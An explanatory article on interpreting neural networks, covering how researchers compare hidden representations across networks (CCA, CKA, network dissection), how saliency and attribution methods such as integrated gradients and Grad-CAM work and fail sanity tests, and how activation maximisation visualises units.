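# Interpreting neural networks through their intermediate representations, one model or many at a time

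## Hidden representations and the problem of comparing them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a likely next word. It does this in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using adjustable numbers called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the right ones. The trained network may work very well, but the procedure doesn't produce an explanation of how it works.

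The layers between a neural network's input and output are called hidden layers, although anyone who has the network can run an input through it and record every number these layers produce. Some researchers study what the hidden layers of one trained network respond to. Others compare two networks, or hundreds, to see whether they have come to work in the same way. This comparison is hard even with every number recorded, because networks can compute the same function in an enormous number of ways.

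### From layers to a matrix

A network with three layers is three functions applied in turn: f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) use this form for any number of layers and define a representation from it. For each input, a layer outputs a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a unit, and the number at that position is the unit's activation for that input. Stacking the lists for n inputs gives a matrix X with n rows and p columns, one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs.

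Here is a very small one, for three photographs and a layer of two units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo A | 1 | 0 |
| Photo B | 0 | 2 |
| Photo C | 3 | 1 |

Each row of the matrix gives the layer's response to one photograph, and each column gives one unit's response to all the photographs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses the columns, treating a unit as a vector with one entry per input and a layer as the subspace those vectors span. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) starts from the rows and measures how similar the layer's responses are for each pair of inputs. Either way, the matrix describes the layer only on the chosen inputs. A full description would need the layer's responses to every possible input, which Raghu and colleagues dismiss as infeasible, and they are in any case interested in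 natural images rather than random noise.

What counts as a layer, and so as a row or a column, depends on the design of the network.

In a convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, a layer slides small learned filters across the picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe layers that convolve the previous layer's output with the filters, set negative results to zero, then optionally keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and even out the contrast. Their first layer has 96 filters and yields 96 maps, or channels, of 55 by 55 positions each. Raghu and colleagues give two ways to flatten such maps into a matrix. The first treats each channel as a unit and each position in each image as a separate row, which gives 96 columns and 3,025 rows per image. The second treats every position in every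 channel as its own unit, which gives 290,400 columns and one row per image. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, average each channel over all its positions, which keeps 96 columns and one row per image but discards information about position in the picture. A comparison of two networks can depend on which of these matrices the researcher builds.

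A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. In *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) write the rule as hₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, hₜ), where xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the current state, and F is the same function at every step. A second function computes the output from the state. Each column of X is then one coordinate of the hidden state, and each row is the hidden state for one sequence at one step.

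Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold one vector for each. A row of X usually represents one token in its context. In each layer, a self-attention sublayer moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward sublayer processes each token's vector separately. Kornblith and colleagues compared the 12 sublayers of transformer encoders, all of equal width, and found that the two types of sublayer differ in the scale of their features. "Layer 5 of a transformer" is therefore slightly imprecise without specifying which sublayer the activations come from.

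### Why the weights give no direct comparison

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. Each network's top guess was right for between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the test images. These similar scores don't show whether the networks learned the same representations or different ones that work about equally well.

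Subtracting one network's weights from another's does not show whether the two learned different things, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. If two units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's outputs do not change. As Li and colleagues point out, any trained network therefore has many equivalents that differ only in the order of their units. A layer of 96 units has 96 factorial orderings, about 10^150, and nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same one.

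A second, broader freedom is that a layer's input can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing its output, if the layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. Suppose a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer, takes in X and computes XW, where W holds its weights. For any invertible square matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W gives (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW. Kornblith and colleagues write the full layer as σ(XW + β), with a constant β and a nonlinear function σ, but both are applied after the product, so the layer's output is still the same.

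The three earlier photographs illustrate both freedoms. Suppose the next layer has a single unit with weights 2 and −1, and A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The inverse of A has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1).

| | Original X | Units swapped | XA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Photo B | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Photo C | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Next layer's weights | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (3, −1) |
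| Output for A, B, C | 2, −2, 5 | 2, −2, 5 | 2, −2, 5 |

The networks have different weights, (2, −1) and (3, −1), but produce the same outputs, so whether they appear to differ depends on whether we compare weights or outputs.

Swapping units preserves the distances between photographs, but multiplying by A changes them. In the original X, photo A is equally far from B and C (about 2.24 from each), while in XA it is 1.41 from B and 3.61 from C. The earlier layer can also produce its outputs in any order by reordering its own weights, because negative values are set to zero separately for each unit. It can't in general produce an arbitrary mixture of those outputs, because mixing them before setting negatives to zero differs from mixing them afterwards. The next layer could use XA just as well as X, but that doesn't show whether training would ever produce XA.

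Researchers disagree about which differences between representations a comparison should ignore. Raghu and colleagues wanted it to ignore every invertible linear transformation, since a following layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues replied that a transformation that stretches some directions and shrinks others changes what the network learns, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also found that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large directions of variation, which suggests that scale carries information worth keeping. Their argument seems stronger for networks produced by ordinary training, but it does not settle which differences to ignore in every case, and they themselves call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem.

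### Outputs, representations and algorithm

Two networks can have three different things in common, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Two networks can share outputs, meaning that they give the same answer to the same input. This is a stronger condition than equal accuracy, since two networks that are each right 59 per cent of the time may be wrong about different photographs. They can share representations, meaning that their matrices at some layer match apart from differences that don't matter, such as the order of units. And they can share an algorithm, meaning that they get from input to output by the same sequence of steps, described at a higher level than the weights.

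To decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, one network might keep a single flag and flip it at every 1. Another might count the 1s and check at the end whether the total is odd. Their outputs agree on every string, but their hidden states differ because the flag takes only two values while the count keeps growing. A third network might also flip a flag but store it as a mixture across several units. Its matrix would look nothing like the first network's, yet it would run the same algorithm. Cotler and colleagues start from this last possibility, that networks with vastly different weights may carry out the same high-level computation.

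Some inferences between the three do hold. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks clearly differ in their outputs, and the final classification layer alone can't explain the difference, their representations must differ somewhere. But networks with equal outputs can have quite different matrices, as the table of photographs shows. Outputs may also agree only because the test inputs are easy, and then differ on inputs unlike the training data. A high similarity score between representations can also mislead, because the measure may ignore a difference that matters for the networks being compared.

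Inferring a network's algorithm from its representations is the hardest step to justify. A representation describes the network's state at only one layer, and two networks can compute the same representation in different ways or use it differently in later layers.

### Two lines of work

Early work on interpreting single networks focused on image classifiers. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues searched for the input that most activates a chosen unit by starting from an image and repeatedly changing it to raise the activation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this idea to the class scores of a network trained on ImageNet, and added saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on an output. The same year, Zeiler and Fergus traced activity in the middle layers back to the patterns in the image that caused it.

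In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) asked whether a representation changes in a simple, predictable way when someone flips or rotates the picture. Most of the paper concerns one network at a time, but it also belongs to the line of work that compares networks. Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether the differences between networks retrained on the same data are "genuine or just apparent", and tested this by joining the front of one network to the back of another.

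Comparing neural networks predates the deep-learning boom and began partly in philosophy. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, asked what it would take for two minds to have similar mental states. They proposed comparing the distances between activations, to see whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close in the other. This method doesn't require matching individual units, so it works even when the networks have different numbers of units, as they did in some of the experiments. Neuroscientists had also run into the problem of matching units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the difficulty of deciding which unit of a computer model should correspond to which recorded cell or patch of brain tissue.

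In 2015, Li and colleagues looked for each unit's counterpart in another network and found close matches for some units but not others. Raghu and colleagues then compared subspaces instead of single units, using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of units in two layers that correlate most. Morcos and colleagues refined the method and applied it to groups of networks, including one set of 200. Kornblith and colleagues replaced CCA with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another.

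Earlier studies suggested that the middle layers of separately trained networks have little in common, but centered kernel alignment (CKA) consistently identified matching layers. The studies used similar kinds of networks, so much of the difference in results must come from the choice of measure.

### The kinds of evidence

Inspection is the most direct approach: a researcher looks at images or scores that indicate what drives a unit or an output, but has to judge what they mean. Decoding gives a quantitative result. The researcher trains a small model, or probe, to predict something about the input from a layer's activations, and measures its accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues trained probes on the layers of a network eight times deeper than their basic one. Accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding little.

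Neither kind shows that the network uses what the researcher found. Researchers test that by intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations. Raghu and colleagues discarded all but 25 well-chosen directions in a layer of 512 units, and the network lost almost no accuracy, even without retraining. Exchanging parts between networks goes a step further. Lenc and Vedaldi fed the output of one network's early layers into another's late layers, which tests whether the second network can use what the first one computes.

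Statistical methods such as CCA and CKA measure how two networks' activation matrices are related, without changing either network. They take little compute, which makes population studies possible, though comparing 200 networks in pairs already takes 19,900 comparisons. Cotler and colleagues avoid pairwise comparison by training an additional network to imitate all the others and placing each of those networks as a point on a common map.

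All these methods can mislead, so researchers also run tests with a known answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained pairs of networks with identical designs and tested whether a measure would match corresponding layers, such as the third layer of each. There is little reason to trust a measure on harder cases if it fails this simple test, although passing is only modest evidence that it works.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that is unchanged by multiplying a representation by any invertible matrix A can't distinguish two representations if each has linearly independent rows, one per input. The rows can be linearly independent only when the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. For example, with two inputs and two units, if X and Y are both invertible, then multiplying X by A = X⁻¹Y gives Y, regardless of what the two networks compute.

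## Tracing an output back to the input with saliency maps

A saliency map shows which input pixels mattered for one of a network's outputs. The methods that produce these maps, also called attribution methods, define "mattered" in different ways, and much of the argument about them comes from that difference.

### The gradient as a linear approximation

Suppose a classifier computed its score for the class "dog" as S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the list of pixel values and w holds one weight per pixel. Raising a pixel's value by one would change the score by exactly that pixel's weight, so the size of the weight would be a sensible measure of the pixel's importance.

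A deep network isn't linear, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it. Simonyan and colleagues took the first-order Taylor expansion:

S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Collecting the constants into b = S(I₀) − w·I₀ recovers the linear form. The vector w is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, computes w in one backward pass with the weights held fixed. Each colour pixel has three entries in w, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value.

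The map therefore highlights the pixels that need the smallest change to move the score, and Simonyan and colleagues expected these to lie on the object. To check, they used colour segmentation to turn the maps into bounding boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4 per cent against the winner's 29.9, but their network had trained only on image labels, not object positions. So the gradient carries information about where the object is. This doesn't establish whether the network relied on the object, since it may also have used the background.

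### Three ways back through a ReLU

Most of these networks set negative values to zero with the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). On the way back, a signal R reaches each ReLU from the layer above, and methods differ in when they let it through. Ordinary backpropagation lets R through only if the ReLU's forward input X was positive. The deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and Fergus used to trace activity back to the image, lets R through only if R is positive, whatever X was. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which lets R through only if both X and R are positive.

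| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input X | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above R | 5 | 4 | −3 | −6 |
| Backpropagation | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the backpropagation row is a true derivative. Unit 2 was off for this image, so a tiny change to the input couldn't have affected the output through it, but the deconvolutional network still passes its signal back. Unit 3 was on and pushed the score down, but guided backpropagation drops its signal. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvolutional network and backpropagation perform the same calculation except at the ReLU.

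Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation because their network had no max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The deconvolutional network relies on a record of where each maximum was in those layers, and without it the method failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network. Guided backpropagation gave clean pictures without the record, which made it attractive, though later tests gave reasons to distrust those pictures.

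### Occlusion and Grad-CAM

Zeiler and Fergus also tried something more direct, which was to cover part of the image and watch the classifier's output. The score for a patch p is

S(x) − S(x with p covered)

Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and measures the actual change in the output rather than a slope. It needs no access to the hidden layers, but it requires one run of the network per patch, and the result depends on the patch size and on what covers the patch. Occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. If a photograph shows two dogs, for example, covering either one may leave the "dog" score unchanged.

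Grad-CAM, from Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues, starts from an intermediate layer, usually the last convolutional one. Write Aᵏ for the map of activations in channel k, and Z for the number of positions in that map. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score over the positions to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

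If two channels have weights 0.5 and −1, a position with activations 4 and 1 gets 0.5×4 − 1×1 = 1. A position with activations 2 and 3 gets 0.5×2 − 1×3 = −2, which the final ReLU turns into 0, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. The map is as coarse as the layer's grid. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to recover pixel-level detail.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

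A gradient describes the network only right next to the input, which can give an odd answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network's output depends only on an input x. The output equals x between x = 0 and x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives x no importance, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

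Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′ to stand for the absence of the input, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is 1/2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole change in output. The attributions from integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

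Sundararajan and colleagues also wanted attributions to be the same for any two networks that compute the same function, which they call implementation invariance. They proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients also treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys several such proofs and points out that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, which narrows the result.

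The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, even in a picture of a black cat. Even with the same baseline, reasonable methods can split credit differently. For F = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. A method from the economics of cost sharing, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch on, gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

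### Randomising the network

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what the network learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways.

The weight test replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers block by block, from the output down to the input, in 17 steps. It compared the saliency map at each step with the original, mainly by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels. The test was repeated on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

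The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed in the weight test, where a network with random weights gave almost the same picture of a bird as the trained one. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit.

With integrated gradients, Adebayo and colleagues found that the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers if they kept the signs of the scores, but much of it remained if they took absolute values. The outline of the bird was then still visible after they had randomised several blocks. This happens because the formula multiplies the gradient by (x − x′), so the image appears in the map whatever the gradient is. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and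 colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents evidence that the results of these tests depend on the data. An MNIST image is one digit on an empty background, so a map has little else to highlight, and even a network that memorised random labels had to use the digit's pixels. The study therefore used purpose-built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Both it and the plain gradient passed the tests.

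This objection to the digit experiments seems fair, and it means that a pass or a fail applies to a method on a particular dataset. It doesn't explain the Inception result, where the map persisted after every trained weight was lost. Passing also doesn't show that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Removing the important pixels

Another test is to delete the pixels that a method ranks highest and see how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found a serious flaw in doing this without retraining the network. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet and got 76.68 per cent accuracy. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained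 on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

ROAR (for "remove and retrain") tests a saliency method by removing the features it ranks highest and retraining the model from scratch after each removal. Its first test used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and a deliberately wrong ranking that put the 12 useless features on top. Without retraining, removing useless features quickly lowered accuracy, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features were removed.

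They then applied ROAR to 18 estimators on three image datasets, training five networks for each combination of estimator and share of pixels removed. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, as VarGrad does, worked far better than random choice.

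ROAR's results don't quite show that the plain gradient is useless. ROAR measures how much a task needs the highlighted pixels, which is related to how much one particular network used them, but not the same. The retrained network is a different network from the one that produced the map, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Neighbouring pixels also carry much the same information, so if the original network relied on certain pixels and the new one can use their neighbours instead, accuracy will stay high even though the map was right.

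### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to an image that would alter its saliency map as much as possible without being noticeable to a person or changing the predicted label. They sampled 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. For each image, they took up to 300 small steps in the direction that most changed the map, keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the top-ranked pixels, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third moved importance into a region chosen beforehand. All three methods they attacked in the main experiments (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input) could give very different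 maps for images that look identical.

This instability is alarming for a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy, but it may come from the network rather than the map. Ghorbani and colleagues explain it by the shape of the network's function, which consists of many nearly flat pieces joined at angles. A small change to an image can move it from one piece to another with a different slope, so the gradient map may be accurate for both images.

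### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can safely infer from an attribution. A typical question is whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. They treat this as a statistical test between two possible behaviours of the model near the input. The test's specificity is how reliably it accepts the first behaviour when that is the true one, and its sensitivity is how reliably it rejects the first behaviour when the second is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models in question.

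The main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients qualify, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many subsets of the other features. For all of them,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

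A user who ignored the model and tossed a coin would do just as well.

The saturation example shows why. With one variable, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′), however f behaves in between. Take x = 2 and a baseline of 0. The functions 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x/2 both get an attribution of 1, as does a function that climbs from 0 to 2 at x = 1 and then falls to 1 at x = 2. But at x = 2 the first is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling, so the attribution can't distinguish these behaviors. Bilodeau and colleagues construct pairs of functions with the same attribution but different local behavior for any number of features.

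The gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change at x = 2, where nudging x doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients gives 1 because it measures the total change in the output from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, over a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient perfectly describes the effect of changing the input.

The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, as a black image nearly always does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models aren't, and the usual methods work for them.

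The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might produce only well-behaved networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each and 20 test examples. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a small linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, and few people want to know what one pixel does. Still, the results give little reason to expect that training alone makes these methods reliable.

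Despite the theorem, a user can still answer these questions by running the model many times with altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for ten pixels and a function with limited slope, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which a computer has checked in the proof language Lean, assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different features. The result matters for saliency maps because neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated.

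### Attribution in transformers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Image transformers cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token, which gives researchers something new to trace: the attention matrices, whose entries determine how much each token takes from every other. Attention rollout multiplies them together. With A the attention matrix of layer L, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads, and I the identity matrix,

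R_L = ½(A + I)R_{L−1}, starting from R₀ = I

The identity represents the part of each token that bypasses the attention step. The map is the final matrix's row for the classification token, and the network computes its answer from this token. The formula doesn't include the class, so the map is the same whether it is used to explain "dog" or "cat". Another approach, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs. AttnLRP extends LRP with rules for attention.

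In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and its relative Grad-CAM++ scored best at placing importance inside the box around the object, including on most transformers. A stricter test, based on the object's exact outline, showed that they scored well largely because the box test is too easy. Both methods were also unstable under small input changes on transformers where every patch can attend to every other. Attention rollout was consistently stable but located objects poorly, and it could run on only one of the seven transformer variants.

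Attention rollout also does poorly on patch-removal tests. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) masks an image's 196 patches one at a time, once from least to most important and once in the reverse order. The faithfulness score is the gap between the two resulting curves, so higher is better.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| LRP | 0.340 | 0.403 |
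| AGCAM | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 |

BiCAM is the paper's own method, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, also reports the highest scores for the method it introduces. On questions answered correctly in one benchmark, the new method scored 0.603 when the test restored the most important parts first, compared with 0.560 for AttnLRP and 0.541 for attention rollout. AttnLRP also scored higher than rollout on this measure when the model's answer was wrong.

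Neither test retrains the network, so Hooker and colleagues' objection applies to both. Faithfulness correlation, a popular measure that may not work at all, removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the drop in score matches their total attribution. Nishankar and colleagues found that it hardly separates good methods from bad. In *HiLRP* (2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 10 networks, it was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be computed. In the same benchmark, no earlier attribution method was reliable across all the transformer families.

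There is less evidence from the randomisation tests here. Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and cost, but didn't randomise any weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer designed so that its output splits into contributions from each patch passed the test. Its maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. The paper takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions, but the test can't show that.

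As of 2026, none of these methods has passed every kind of test on transformers. Attention rollout is a reasonable choice for producing a stable map, but it is poor at locating the object. AttnLRP is better for predicting how the model's output changes when parts of the image are removed.

### From a map to the layers between

Even a perfect saliency map would contain little about the hidden layers, since it relates only the two ends of the network. Here are two networks that compute the same function:

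f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose two networks, f and g, both output x when x is at most 1, and output 1 when x is larger. At x = 2, f has one hidden unit with activation 0, while g has three, with activations 2, 0 and 1. The gradient is 0 for both, and integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give 1 for both. The attributions match because both methods satisfy implementation invariance, which means that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted attribution methods to have this property, but it also prevents the attributions from revealing how a network computes its function.

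Guided backpropagation does distinguish these two networks, giving 0 for f and 1 for g at x = 2, because its rule depends on the signs of the values inside each network. But we can't tell from these results what the hidden units do, and a difference between two such maps may come from the backward rule as much as from the networks' computation.

Grad-CAM uses a hidden layer directly, but it adds all the channels into a single heatmap, so two layers with entirely different channels can produce the same result. A bright patch over a dog's head could come from one channel for heads or from separate channels for ears, fur and eyes.

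Similar maps from two networks are therefore weak evidence of similar computation. The networks may compute the same function by different steps, as f and g do, or they may compute different functions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that models with equal attributions can behave in opposite ways near the input. If the method mostly traces edges, the maps will agree because both networks received the same photograph.

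Differences between two networks' saliency maps can be more informative than similarities, at least for the plain gradient. If the gradients differ at the same input, the networks compute different functions around that input, so their internal steps can't be identical. But the maps don't show the layer where the networks start to differ. To find it, researchers have to examine the hidden activations, or change them and observe the output, as in activation patching.

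## Visualising what excites a unit or a layer

To learn what a unit responds to, researchers can search a collection of real inputs for the ones that activate it most, or compute an artificial input that does. They can also study a whole layer at once by reconstructing images from its activations or drawing a map of those activations.

### The strongest real examples

To collect top-activating examples, a researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network, records one unit's activation for each, and looks at the few images with the highest activations. A channel in a convolutional network has an activation at every position, so the researcher can also crop each image to the patch that produced its highest activation.

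For each channel in a random selection, Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest responses, each beside its deconvolutional projection. The patterns grew more complex in deeper layers.

| Layer | What its channels responded to |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, and edges combined with colours |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh patterns and text |
| 4 | Parts typical of a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
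| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

The patches for one layer-5 channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background. A person looking only at the photographs could easily have missed this.

A strong response also does not mean that the output depends on the unit. In a photograph of a car, the channel with the strongest response in layer 5 responded to the lettering on the car, but covering the wheel affected the classifier most. The pictures still helped with network design by showing that the early layers of an existing network captured very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. So Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first layer's filters from 11 to 7 pixels across and moved them in smaller steps, and classification improved.

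### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Naming the theme of nine patches takes judgement. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced that judgement with a score. Its dataset, Broden, merges several labelled image collections and covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

For each channel k, the method finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the dataset. It enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the image and marks the region Mₖ(x) where the activation reaches the threshold. It then compares this region with L_c(x), the region labelled with concept c:

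IoU = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums run over the images. If a channel marks 300 pixels, the label "dog" covers 500 and they share 100, the score is 100/700, or about 0.14. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04, and it takes the label with the highest score. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its channels detect.

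To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated units of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise places. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth, compared with 82 and 91 per cent of labels written by people. Part of the gap arises because Broden has few labels for low-level patterns. A unit that consistently tracks something Broden has no label for will still score badly.

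They also tested whether single units are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation Q to the 256 activations in AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new coordinate mixed all the old ones. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80 per cent. The next layer can undo a rotation, or any other invertible matrix, so two networks can compute exactly the same function and have very different numbers of detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than would be expected of arbitrary axes.

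### Synthesising an input

Activation maximisation, the method that Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, dispenses with the dataset. It typically starts from random noise, and each step follows the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels. Without further constraints the result usually looks like noise to a person, so the method subtracts a penalty R:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

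Here a(x) is the activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A simple choice for R is the sum of the squared pixel values, with zero standing for mid-grey. If the unit were linear, with a(x) = w·x, the best value for pixel i would be wᵢ/(2λ). Pixels with zero weight would be grey, and doubling λ would halve the contrast of the rest. Real units aren't linear, but *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes much the same outcome, with mostly grey images containing a few edges and patches of colour.

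More elaborate penalties use a second model, trained on real images, to favour probable pictures. Montavon and colleagues compared the options on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier was fully certain about every synthetic digit, but the digits looked sharp and realistic only when a learned image model was used. The realism therefore came from the image model, which can hide a fault in the classifier. If a "boat" unit really responds to water, for example, a strong image model might still add a convincing boat. Montavon and colleagues advise using a weak image model to check a classifier, and a stronger one to learn about a concept the classifier already gets right.

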